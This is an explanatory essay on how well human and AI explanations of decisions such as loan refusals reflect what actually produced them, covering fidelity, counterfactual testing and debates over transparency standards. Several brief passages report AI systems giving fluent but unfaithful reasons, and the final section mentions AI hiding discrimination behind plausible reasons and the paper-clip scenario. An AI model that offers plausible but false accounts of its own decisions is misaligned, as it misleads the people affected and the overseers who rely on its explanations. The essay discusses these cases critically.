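# Strengths and weaknesses of human and AI explanations

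## What an explanation of a decision is and how it can fail

Judges, doctors and bank staff often have to give reasons for their decisions about other people. AI systems now make or prepare many of the same decisions, and there are several ways to get reasons from these systems too. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how well people's stated reasons match what actually influenced their decisions. Computer scientists have more recently studied the same question for software. Human and AI explanations fail in different ways, which matters to anyone who has to rely on an explanation, contest a decision or write a law that requires reasons.

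Suppose a customer asks a bank for a 48-month loan and a loan officer turns her down. When she asks why, he answers that she has been in her job for only eight months. Now suppose a scoring model made the decision instead. This is a program that has learned from past loans to estimate the risk that a borrower will not repay. The customer gets a letter explaining the decision. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces such a letter, about a case from a public set of German credit records. It was written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text). The letter tells the applicant that the estimated risk was 70%, against a limit of 25% for approval, and that the length of the loan counted most against the application, while credit history counted in its favour. It adds that a loan closer to 18 months would do most to improve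 the chances next time.

Both answers sound reasonable. Either could be false.

### One decision or the whole system

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular decision. The paper, by a Harvard group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, also compares the explanations that people and AI systems can give. In the customer's case, the inputs are the facts in her application and the decision is to refuse it. The explanation has to be in terms she can understand, so describing the flow of bits through the scoring model or the signals between the officer's neurons would not help her.

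An explanation must also address the particular decision. If the bank published its whole lending policy, the applicant would know how it decides but still not know why it refused her, because the same model may turn down one applicant over payment history and the next over income. Researchers call an account of one decision local and an account of the whole system global.

European law has had to draw this line. In Austria a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the assessment and how. Handing over the algorithm would not do, according to the court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). (A global description does sometimes answer the local question. If the bank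 scores applicants with a one-page table of points, a customer who has the table can add up her own score.)

### Three questions an explanation may answer

A good explanation lets an observer work out how much a given input affected the decision. For Doshi-Velez and colleagues, this means an explanation should answer at least one of three questions. What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases get the same one?

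The US rule on refused credit mostly concerns the main factors behind the decision. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short". If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed.

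The customer probably cares more about what would have changed the result. Answering that requires a counterfactual, which is a case identical to the original except for stated changes, such as her application with 18 months instead of 48. The European court thought that this sort of information could be appropriate.

Knowing a true reason for a decision doesn't always tell someone what to change, because a second reason may be enough on its own to produce the same decision. Suppose the bank refuses every loan over 36 months and also refuses everyone with less than a year in their job. Our customer fails both rules, but the letter mentions only the length of the loan. She applies again for 18 months, and the bank refuses her again because of her job. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes the same problem in American public housing, where a family can be ineligible both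 because it has too many assets and because it owns a suitable home.

A set of facts is a sufficient reason if it guarantees the refusal whatever else changes and no smaller part of it does. Here there are two sufficient reasons, $R_1=\{\text{loan length}\}$ and $R_2=\{\text{time in job}\}$. Changing the facts an explanation cites can reverse the refusal if and only if they include at least one fact from every sufficient reason. An explanation that cites only the loan length misses $R_2$, so changing the loan length alone won't reverse the refusal. Arunkumar V adds that the change must leave the request itself intact. A customer who can only afford the payments over 48 months gains little from advice to ask for an 18-month loan.

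Suppose her neighbour, with the same income and the same length of loan, got the money. A bank may properly treat income as decisive, but if it gives income a lot of weight for one applicant and hardly any for another who looks the same, its decisions become hard to predict and trust. Neither the officer's answer nor the letter shows whether the bank does this, because each covers only one case.

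### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what actually produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its audience, whether or not it has fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers on language software to keep the two apart, and work such as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still starts from their distinction. (Researchers on language models usually write "faithfulness" for fidelity.)

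Suppose the scoring model marked the customer down because her car is twelve years old. A letter saying so would have fidelity, but she would find it absurd. She would accept a letter about unstable employment much more readily, but it would be false. Under the CFPB commentary, the lender must disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its bearing on creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

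An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but doesn't reflect how the decision was made. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons, and assumes those reasons produced the prediction. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a 2026 paper on lending, Pratama and Tseng found that a small language model presented factors that reduce risk as factors that increase it. They argue that fluent prose makes a baseless reason more persuasive than the correct one.

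An explanation's fidelity doesn't depend on whether the decision was right. Suppose the loan officer misreads a customer's eight years in her job as eight months, refuses the loan for that reason and tells her so. His explanation has full fidelity even though his decision was bad, and it lets her correct the mistake. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates "decision accuracy" from "explanation accuracy" for this reason.

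Fidelity also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so in some cases it will not match the real process. Jacovi and Goldberg see no point in continuing to prove that explanation methods are imperfect. They would rather know when a method is faithful enough for its purpose. A letter listing the top three factors may be enough for the customer but far too little for an engineer looking for a fault.

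### Explanations after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is one given after the decision. It can still have fidelity, as when the officer works down a checklist, writes "under a year in job, refuse" and reads his note back to the customer a week later.

A post-hoc rationalisation lacks fidelity because it gives acceptable reasons that did not produce the decision. Suppose the officer disliked the customer's accent, decided to refuse her, and then found the eight months in her file. The customer would hear the same explanation if the eight months had been the real reason, so she cannot tell the difference from the conversation.

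*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that people's spoken explanations are also post-hoc, and that the brains producing them are as closed to inspection as any software. So the ability to give reasons does not make a decision-maker transparent. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) uses "post-hoc rationalisation" more loosely, for any explanation that an outside observer could have constructed, even one that predicts the system's behaviour well. In the narrower sense, calling an explanation a post-hoc rationalisation is an accusation that needs evidence.

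If the officer knows that the accent influenced his decision, he is lying. If he sincerely believes that the job was his reason, he is confabulating. Confabulation is a false account of one's own behaviour, given sincerely. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) prefers a wider definition, which requires only that the account lack proper grounds, not that it be false, since a person with no access to the relevant evidence can still be right by luck. In one of Bortolotti's examples, which is similar to the loan case, a company director chooses between two equally good candidates partly out of bias, but may sincerely cite the winner's confidence and experience as the reason.

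Some of these answers can be read more charitably. Bortolotti notes that people may hear "why did you do that?" as a request for good reasons rather than a history of what went on in their heads. An officer who hears the question that way is offering a justification, although the customer will take it as an explanation. The term "confabulation" applies to language models only by analogy, because it is unclear what it would mean for one to be sincere.

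### Getting the same result twice

A decision or its explanation is reproducible if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result. The decision and the explanation need separate checks. If the bank kept the data and the version of the scoring model it used, it can re-enter the application and should get 70% again.

The explanation may change even when the decision does not. LIME, a widely used program for explaining other systems' decisions, generates applications slightly different from the customer's, has the model score each one, and fits a simple formula to the results. Because it picks the variants at random, its explanations can differ from one run to the next, as Pratama and Tseng note. The officer's decision is itself hard to repeat, because nobody can return him to the moment before he opened the file.

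A reproducible explanation can be consistently wrong. If a bank printed "insufficient income" on every refusal, its explanations would be perfectly reproducible, but they would be faithful only when income happened to be the reason for the refusal.

### Four sources of explanation

Explanations come from four main sources. People can report on their own decisions, as the officer did. An interpretable model, like the table of points, is simple or structured enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. An explanation tool, like LIME, is a separate program or model that explains another system's decisions. A language model can also explain its own answer in words, which is called a self-explanation.

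Claude, a language model, wrote the letter to the customer but did not make the decision, so the letter belongs with the explanation tools. Claude worked from figures supplied by SHAP, a tool that divides a model's score among the inputs according to how much each contributed. The letter matches those figures perfectly by the check in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, but this does not show whether the figures accurately reflect the scoring model. Pratama and Tseng describe such figures as evidence about a model, "not a transcript of it".

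Lenders have chosen interpretable models because they seem safe. Lipton cites FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which chose logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted factors, partly because people can interpret it. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that should be tested in the same way as the output of an explanation tool.

### Why fidelity is hard to measure

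Usually nobody can check an explanation against the process that actually produced the decision. There is no record of the officer's train of thought. The bank could print every number in the scoring model, but Sheh and Monteath observe that for all but trivial problems such a printout is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. A single refusal is also consistent with many explanations, such as that the loan was too long, the job too new or the postcode wrong.

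Asking people which explanation seems right only measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge fidelity by eye would already understand the model and need no explanation. They are equally wary of asking whether explanations help people do their jobs. Software could show bank staff sensible-looking reasons when its score is right and gibberish when the score is wrong. Staff would make better decisions with it, even though the reasons had nothing to do with how the model works.

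Researchers test an explanation's fidelity indirectly, often with counterfactuals. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat an explanation of application $x$ as a small rule, $e_x$, that makes predictions. A tester makes slightly altered applications $x'$ and counts how often the rule agrees with the scoring model $f$, meaning $e_x(x')=f(x')$. If they agree on 17 of 20 variants, the explanation is 85% faithful near $x$, and the tester can see which three cases it gets wrong.

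An explanation in ordinary words can't be run like a rule to generate predictions, so a reader has to make them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether people who have seen a language model's self-explanation predict its answer to a related case better than people who haven't. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a more direct test, in which the model proposes an edit to the input that should reverse its own answer and the researchers check whether it does.

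Altered cases are hard to choose well. Cutting the customer's loan from 48 months to 18 more than doubles her monthly payment. If the model still refuses her, the length may never have mattered, or the higher payment may now be the reason. At the bank with two rules, the loan's length and the customer's job were each enough for a refusal, so a tester who changed one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had counted. Mayne and colleagues criticise some earlier tests for varying a single factor and others for producing cases unlike anything in real data. They take their own altered cases from existing records that differ in up to two features.

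The other common method is to plant an influence. A tester could slip a note reading "a colleague had doubts about this one" into a randomly chosen half of a stack of otherwise identical loan files. If officers refuse the marked files more often, the note had an effect, and if none of them mentions it, their explanations as a group omit a real influence. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson used a related method in the 1970s. As Bortolotti recounts the study, they had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings, so that no difference in quality could be the reason. Such designs seldom show which people the influence affected. Some officers with a marked file would have refused the loan anyway, and they are truthful when they leave the note out of their reasons.

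## The view that people and AI systems have opposite strengths

In 2017 the European Union had recently debated whether its new data protection law should give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues took up a wider question: should the law expect from AI systems the explanations it already expects from people? To answer it they compared how well each can explain a decision, and summed up the comparison in a small table. In slightly plainer words, it runs:

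| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Can explain after the fact | Reproducible; feel no social pressure |
| Weaknesses | May be inaccurate and unreliable; feel social pressure | Need engineering in advance, explicit taxonomies and storage |

The "taxonomies" are lists of terms that people understand, such as income or sepsis, and designers build a system to explain itself in those terms.

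### The reasoning behind the table

Doshi-Velez and colleagues assume that as people make decisions, they gather and keep the information needed to explain them, without being told to. For example, a doctor who gives no reasons for a diagnosis can still explain it in court if it turns out to be wrong and the patient sues. Society can therefore wait until someone asks for an explanation before deciding whether it is worth the trouble. Many medical providers do require doctors to take notes, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat compulsory records as the exception.

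It is a large assumption. Elsewhere in the same paper, the group cites Nisbett and Wilson's work and calls people "notoriously inaccurate" when they give reasons after the fact. The human strength in the table is therefore only that a person can nearly always produce an explanation when asked, though that explanation may lack fidelity.

The group uses juries as its example of social pressure. American law does not compel jurors to explain why they believed a witness, partly because having to answer to the public could push them towards popular verdicts that are legally wrong. The group sees no need to shield AI systems this way, since social pressure cannot alter how they decide. This argument is about pressure on the decision. The group says much less about how pressure can also distort the explanation, as it might for the loan officer who disliked a customer's accent.

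Now suppose a program made the diagnosis, and the hospital had set it to erase each patient's data after use. That saves space and protects privacy, but if the patient sues, nobody can reconstruct what data the program used. The hospital had to decide whether to store the data before using the program on its first patient, a decision it never had to make about its doctors' memories.

If the designers do plan for it, the system can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly. Doshi-Velez and colleagues infer that AI systems "do not suffer from the cognitive biases that make human explanations unreliable", though they add that outsiders may need to look inside a system to check that it stores what it should. This inference skips a step. An exact record contains the numbers that passed through the program, and someone or something still has to turn them into an explanation the patient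 can understand. That can go wrong however good the record is.

Vocabulary is part of the same problem. A doctor already has words like "sepsis" and "hypertension" for certain patterns in a patient's condition. A program that supports clinical decisions may take in tens of thousands of variables, and it generally needs training on many labelled cases to relate them to such words. If a lawsuit later depends on a term nobody anticipated, a person can try to answer using that term, but the program can't without more data. For example, if no one recorded patients' ages, no one can find out which of the other variables were proxies for age.

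In *Designing Artificial Intelligence to Explain Itself*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the paper, Kortz said that people naturally describe their own thinking in terms of cause and effect, "although not always with great accuracy", while designers have to deliberately give AI systems that ability.

### Explaining a decision without opening the system

Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that AI systems are suitable candidates for a duty to explain. They describe the explanations that the law requires as "generally" feasible for AI in the paper and "often" feasible in the summary on their publication page. In both places, they warn that these explanations may sometimes be onerous to provide.

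Their main reason is that a legal explanation requires much less than full knowledge of the system. A court usually wants to know how certain factors affected one outcome, and a tester can find that out by probing, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. Suppose a court asks whether race played an improper part in a loan refusal. The tester resubmits the application with only the race changed. If the decision changes, race made a difference. The group thinks the law requires no further detail, so the lender can keep the workings of its model secret.

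Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made a similar case in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, an applicant learns that the lender refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and would have offered it if she had earned £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about her and leaves out the model's internal state, which may consist of millions of variables. They would often give an applicant several such explanations, because the smallest change that reverses a decision may be one she cannot make.

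Probing is easy when the factor is a box on a form, but harder when the factor is missing from the inputs, because the tester has nothing to change. A system can reconstruct age, gender or social class from shopping patterns without being given them. To test whether a security camera's software treats men and women differently, a tester would need a second face that matched the first in everything except gender. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that designers must be allowed to collect sensitive facts such as race to test whether other inputs stand in for them, and that regulation must stop the rest of the organisation from using those facts. A tester also needs the original application and the same version of the model. Probing a model doesn't require understanding it, but it still requires preparation, which the table lists as a weakness.

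The group also separates the program that explains from the program that decides. A tester can therefore compare an explanation's rule $e_x$ with the decisions of the model $f$ without knowing whether the borrower would have repaid. The explanation has local counterfactual faithfulness if the rule and the model agree when the application $x$ changes slightly.

The restriction to nearby inputs is deliberate. An explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient should also hold for a slightly less frail one, but nobody expects it to hold for a young cancer patient.

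### A loan explanation tested on 20 altered applications

A bank's model refuses a loan to a hypothetical applicant who earns £30,000 a year and already owes £6,000. An explanation tool reports that her income was too low and that £33,000 would have been enough. Written as a rule, $e_x$ is "approve if income is at least £33,000, otherwise refuse".

A tester who can run the model but not look inside it tries seven incomes with three levels of debt. That makes 21 combinations, one of which is the real application, and so 20 altered ones. The model decides them as follows:

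| Debts | £24,000 | £26,000 | £28,000 | £30,000 | £32,000 | £34,000 | £36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | **approve** | approve | approve |
| £6,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse (real case) | refuse | approve | approve |
| £8,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | **refuse** | approve |

The explanation's rule considers only income, so it predicts a refusal in every column up to £32,000 and an approval in the last two. It gets the two cases in bold wrong and the other 18 right:

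$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\mathbf{1}\left[e_x(x'_i)=f(x'_i)\right]=\frac{18}{20}=90\%.$$

(The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ counts 1 for each agreement and 0 for each disagreement.)

Both failures are in rows where the debts differ from hers. The rule is right as long as she owes £6,000, so the tool's statement is true in the sense Wachter and colleagues intend, because their counterfactuals hold every other fact constant. But it can still mislead her. If she relies on what the bank told her, gets a rise to £34,000, borrows another £2,000 for a car and applies again, the model will reject her application.

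The model at this invented bank approves anyone whose income exceeds their debts by at least £27,000. An explanation that gave this rule would have been a little longer, but it would have scored 20 out of 20. Even a perfect score would only show that the explanation worked for income and debt. All 20 applications listed the same time in the job, so the test could not have revealed a rule about that.

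The 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because the model refused 14 of the 20 altered applications. A worthless explanation that predicted refusal for everybody would have scored 70%. If the tester had used only incomes of £30,000 or less, the model would have refused every application, and both this explanation and the tool's would have scored 100%. Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't say how large a "small" change may be, and the score depends heavily on that choice.

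Other measures count different failures. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) discusses precision, the share of the cases an explanation covers that get the same decision as the original. The tool's explanation of the refusal covers incomes below £33,000. The model refused 13 of the 14 altered applications in that range, a precision of 93%. But precision doesn't count the refusal at £34,000, the failure that would hurt the applicant most.

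Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey from Doshi-Velez's research group, that different users can tolerate different errors. A loan applicant needs to know that the decision will change if she acts on the factors listed. A scientist looking for leads may accept some false ones rather than miss a real one. The unexpected refusal therefore matters more to the applicant than the unexpected approval at £32,000, though the plain agreement rate counts them equally.

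Because the agreement rate is a number, regulators could write it into a rule. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that a law might require a system to be explainable for some proportion of its decisions, or in certain kinds of case, leaving room for more complicated logic in the few cases that need it. They also imagine companies that specialise in explaining other companies' systems. Requiring only a set proportion has a weakness, which Subhash and colleagues discuss under the name "homogeneity". Explanations may be less accurate for some groups of people than for others, and an overall figure of 90% could conceal a much lower figure for one group.

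### When to demand an explanation

Explanations take time, so no society can demand one for every decision. Hospitals make newly qualified doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but they don't ask the same of experienced doctors, who make fewer mistakes and whose time is worth more. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that three conditions usually hold when people think a decision-maker owes an explanation.

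First, the decision must affect someone else. An investor may owe someone an explanation for losing a client's money, but not for losing their own. Second, it must be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, usually because someone could then get compensation or decide better next time. A casino gains nothing by learning why a gambler made a winning bet at roulette. Third, there must be a reason to suspect a mistake. The suspicion may come from the inputs, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon or a lender never looks at the applicant's credit report. It may come from the outcome, as when a self-driving car swerves off an empty road. Or it may come from the decision-maker's position, since company directors can sometimes enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense.

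The group treats these conditions as matters of degree. Fairly weak suspicion is enough to justify requiring an explanation when the injury is serious and a court could remedy it, and strong suspicion is enough even when the harm is small. American law doesn't follow the conditions exactly. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a badly designed product, whatever its explanation for the design.

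How serious a decision is, and what society expects of whoever makes it, will be much the same for a person and a program. The table shows how they differ in what each can explain and how easily. The group accepts that it may be possible to ask more of AI systems in some situations and more of people in others. For now, though, it recommends a similar standard for both, under which an AI system should be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to. Its reasons are practical. A lower standard would let a company use software to avoid accountability, and a higher one would make developers spend money or sacrifice performance to provide explanations that have no legal use.

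### Statistics and proofs in place of explanations

The group doesn't think explanation is always the right tool. Building it in costs money, which is hardest on small companies, and can make a system less accurate. If designers have to reject every solution they can't reduce to a few understandable factors, they may reject the one that makes the fewest mistakes. David Weinberger, a member of the working group, went further. In an essay described in Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*, he argued that simplifying complex models until people can follow them defeats the purpose of using them.

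One alternative is statistical evidence about how a system performs overall. If an automatic landing system has fewer incidents than human pilots, that is a reason to use it even if nobody can explain a particular landing. Statistics can expose faults that no single case would show. A bank's records might show that it approves more men than women with otherwise similar applications, even though each refusal looks reasonable by itself. But one woman could not learn from these figures whether her sex had counted against her. Statistics also suit problems where people can agree in advance on what counts as a good outcome and can tolerate some bad outcomes while they collect the data.

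The other alternative is a theoretical guarantee, which is a proof that a system has some property. People trust encryption because mathematicians have proved some of its properties, and they can accept a lottery as fair because it follows a known procedure, even though no one could fully explain why a particular number came up. The group considers such a proof the gold standard where one is possible. But it requires a problem that someone can state completely in formal terms, and most real decisions can't be stated that way. Nobody has a formal definition of a good custody decision, for instance. Explanation is most useful for decisions like these, where the goals are unclear and the inputs may be wrong.

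### What the table leaves to be tested

The table predates language models that explain themselves in words, and these models fit neither column well. In 2017 the group wrote that AI systems, unlike people, cannot refine an explanation afterwards without more training data. Anyone can now ask a language model why it gave an answer, object to the reply and get a different one in new terms, although nobody built a vocabulary for the purpose. This looks like the strength the table lists for people, and it may come with the weakness listed for them too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the reasoning these models write out may increase users' trust because it is plausible, even if it lacks fidelity.

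The group reached most of the entries in the table by argument. Experiments on people and on AI systems can test them:

- When people explain a decision afterwards, how often do they name what actually influenced it?
- Do language models describe their own decisions any more accurately than people do?
- Does an AI system that gets the same case twice give the same decision and the same explanation?
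- Are AI systems free of social pressure if they have learned from human writing and human approval?
- How much of an explanation must designers prepare in advance, and how much can a separate tool supply later?

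## Whether AI systems should have to explain more than people do

The Harvard group recommended in 2017 that the law expect similar explanations from AI systems and from people. Some laws already require more explanation from software than from people. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner point out in *The Human Black-Box* that an Illinois law requires companies that use algorithms to screen job applicants to disclose how the algorithms evaluate them, while recruiters have no duty to explain how they evaluate applicants. Philosophers call this a double standard of transparency and disagree about whether it is justified.

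### Reasons instead of mechanisms

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue against holding AI systems to a higher standard of explanation than people. They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to the idea that it should describe the system's internal workings, since nobody expects a judge to describe what happens in her brain.

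They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to explain what something does. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry, the design stance uses the thing's parts and how they work together, and the intentional stance treats the thing as an agent with beliefs and aims. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving to buy a home. That explains her evening well without mentioning neurons. A complete catalogue of her brain states would be useless to a friend who wanted to know why she didn't come out.

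Zerilli and colleagues think that official decisions have the same form as Mary's. A judge passing sentence has many more beliefs to take into account, but she is still working out what to do. The people affected want to hear the few reasons that mattered most, and usually why she chose this sentence rather than another. If software makes or supports the same decisions, it should give the same kind of explanation.

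Zerilli and colleagues give the example of a car insurer's program that predicts how likely a driver is to have an accident. The insurer could give her a list of factors with plus and minus signs, showing that her age and experience lower the prediction a lot and her trips at night raise it. They compare this list to the remarks a judge makes when passing sentence. The insurer could also tell her that she would have qualified for the lowest price if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

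They also argue that people can't offer deeper explanations. A judge may decide which outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, so that part of the decision gets little scrutiny. Even if the judge states how much weight she gave each factor, it remains unclear how she chose those weights. Expertise doesn't seem to help much. In a review they cite, prejudicial publicity about a case affected judges and jurors in similar ways.

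Their main target is a 2018 report by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. The committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine, law and finance, even if it was less accurate. A study discussed in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) shows the benefits such a rule could sacrifice. In New York decisions about whom to jail before trial, an algorithm identified high-risk defendants so much better than judges did that the courts could in principle jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime.

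The evidence about judges shows that people's stated reasons can be wrong and that society relies on them anyway, but it doesn't show that the insurer's list of factors is right as often as a judge's reasons are. Zerilli and colleagues compare the kinds of explanation that people and software can give, not how often those explanations have fidelity.

### Questions that only software can answer

Kleinberg and colleagues make the bolder claim that software, with the right records, is easier to examine than a person. They write about discrimination, where courts need to determine why someone made a decision and often can't.

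Suppose a firm hires few women, and a woman it rejected sues. The hiring manager testifies that he picked people who seemed like "good workers". He may be lying, or he may not know that her sex influenced him. If her lawyer asks what he would have done had she been a man, he can only guess.

Statistics are of limited help. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that were identical except for the names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. That is good evidence that employers discriminate but, like a bank's approval figures, it can't settle any one case. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *McCleskey v. Kemp*, when a black prisoner on death row presented figures on race and death sentences in Georgia and the court required proof about his own case. Within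 a single firm, there may also be too few decisions to compare. If a firm has made 10 hires in five years and 20 qualifications might be relevant, few applicants will be similar enough.

A court can find out much more if software scored the applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that two programs are involved, a "screener" that scores each applicant and a "trainer" that builds the screener from records of past workers. The court can have someone rerun the screener with the applicant's sex changed, which is the kind of probing the Harvard group proposed. It can also ask which past workers the trainer learned from, what information it had about each of them, and exactly what the firm set it to predict.

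The choice of what a screening system predicts affects whom it selects. A police force that wants officers who make many arrests will recruit different people from one that wants officers who get on well with the community. A firm that trains its software to predict whom its managers would have hired will reproduce the managers' prejudices. No manager could state his own aims as precisely as the software's target is stated. An auditor who has the firm's data can also train a new screener and compare it with the firm's. If the new screener predicts much better, the firm's screener is poorly built, and the auditor can check whether its errors fall mainly on women.

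None of this requires reading the code. Reading it wouldn't help much, because in general the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it.

But the firm does have to keep the training data and both programs. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this, and they warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect. Companies that place advertisements online retrain their systems so often that they may have no copy from the time in question. In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), the same group accepts that algorithms, as people use them today, can increase the risk of discrimination.

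Zerilli and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, as far as they knew, no one had argued that software could be more transparent than people. Kleinberg and colleagues argued almost exactly that within months. Their argument is a good answer to the claim that software is uniquely opaque. It is less helpful as a case for holding software and people to the same standard, because they end by asking firms for records of their software that no one could ever produce for a human mind.

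### How people do on principles written for AI

In a report for NIST, Phillips and colleagues set out four principles for explainable AI and ask how well people meet them when explaining their own decisions.

The first principle, "explanation", only requires a system to supply some evidence or reasons. People can do this in many ways, but putting a decision into words can make the decision worse. For example, people are usually poor at saying outright whether someone is lying, and do better on tasks that measure their impression indirectly. Experts' skills also become harder to describe as practice makes them automatic.

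The second, "meaningful", requires the audience to understand the explanation. Phillips and colleagues report that most of the types of explanation forensic scientists use to explain evidence to juries are misleading or confusing.

The third is "explanation accuracy", or fidelity. People do not reliably achieve it, and they are largely unaware of this.

The last principle, "knowledge limits", requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its answer. Most people, including experts, are bad at estimating their own ability. They are better at judging how sure they are of a particular decision, and this confidence predicts better than chance whether they are right. For instance, an eyewitness's confidence is informative if little time has passed and the questioning hasn't contaminated the memory.

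Phillips and colleagues conclude that people have only a limited ability to meet the four principles. This supports Zerilli and colleagues' low opinion of human explanations, but it doesn't settle what standard AI should meet, because the NIST comparison reviews research on people and doesn't test AI systems on the same tasks. Its findings could even be a reason not to hold AI and people to the same standard. If people's accounts of their own decisions are largely unreliable, AI explanations could be just as unreliable and still meet a rule that they be as accurate as people's.

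### Why people ask less of human decision-makers

Bonezzi and colleagues suspect that people are comfortable with human decision-makers because they wrongly think they understand how other humans decide. To test this, they ran three experiments with about 400 online participants each. Some participants considered how a person assesses a prisoner's risk of reoffending, judges job applicants from videos or diagnoses arthritis from scans, while others considered how an algorithm does the same task.

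Half the participants went straight to rating how well they understood the decision-maker's process, from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"). The other half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they couldn't. Trying to explain something tends to show people how little they know about it. The average ratings were:

| Decision | Person, rated straight away | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
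|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Participants who rated their understanding straight away scored it 1.39 points higher for the judge than for the algorithm. Among those who had to explain first, the gap was 0.19 points. The gap also shrank from 1.77 to 0.80 for the recruiter and from 1.52 to 0.33 for the radiologist.

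Bonezzi and colleagues propose that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person does it in much the same way, but find it harder to assume this of an algorithm. In a further experiment with 400 participants, the researchers told some that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told the others that people find it very difficult. Each participant rated their understanding of the process before and after trying to explain it.

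Among participants who had heard that the task was easy, ratings of their own understanding fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those who had heard it was difficult, the ratings fell by 0.48 and 0.91, a difference that could be due to chance. So changing people's confidence in their own judgement affected how much they overestimated their understanding of the judge, but had no clear effect for the algorithm. In another experiment, people who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist overestimated their understanding of the radiologist much less.

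These experiments make it plausible that the public demands too little explanation from people, or too much from software, partly by mistake. But they measured how well participants felt they understood the decision-maker, not what they thought the law should require. (Bonezzi and colleagues also ran three separate experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers.) The participants had no information about how either decision-maker worked, and a real explanation might weaken or strengthen the illusion. A demand that starts from an illusion may still be justified for some other reason.

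### Whether AI systems go wrong in unfamiliar ways

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, offers such a reason. Hill restates Zerilli and colleagues' argument as two premises:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to think that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Hill rejects the second premise but doesn't dispute the first. Even if a person and an AI system reveal the same amount about how they decide, it can be reasonable to worry more about what remains hidden in the AI system. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so they are fairly alike, and people have had a long time to learn how other people go wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals.

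Hill's most dramatic example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries that an AI system might carry out its instructions so strangely that it turns the universe into paper clips. No human decision-maker would choose that, however obscure their motives. Hill's more ordinary example is racial discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but AI systems may produce new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them. The danger is greater if such a system also gives plausible reasons for its decisions, because the reasons disguise a process that would otherwise alarm people.

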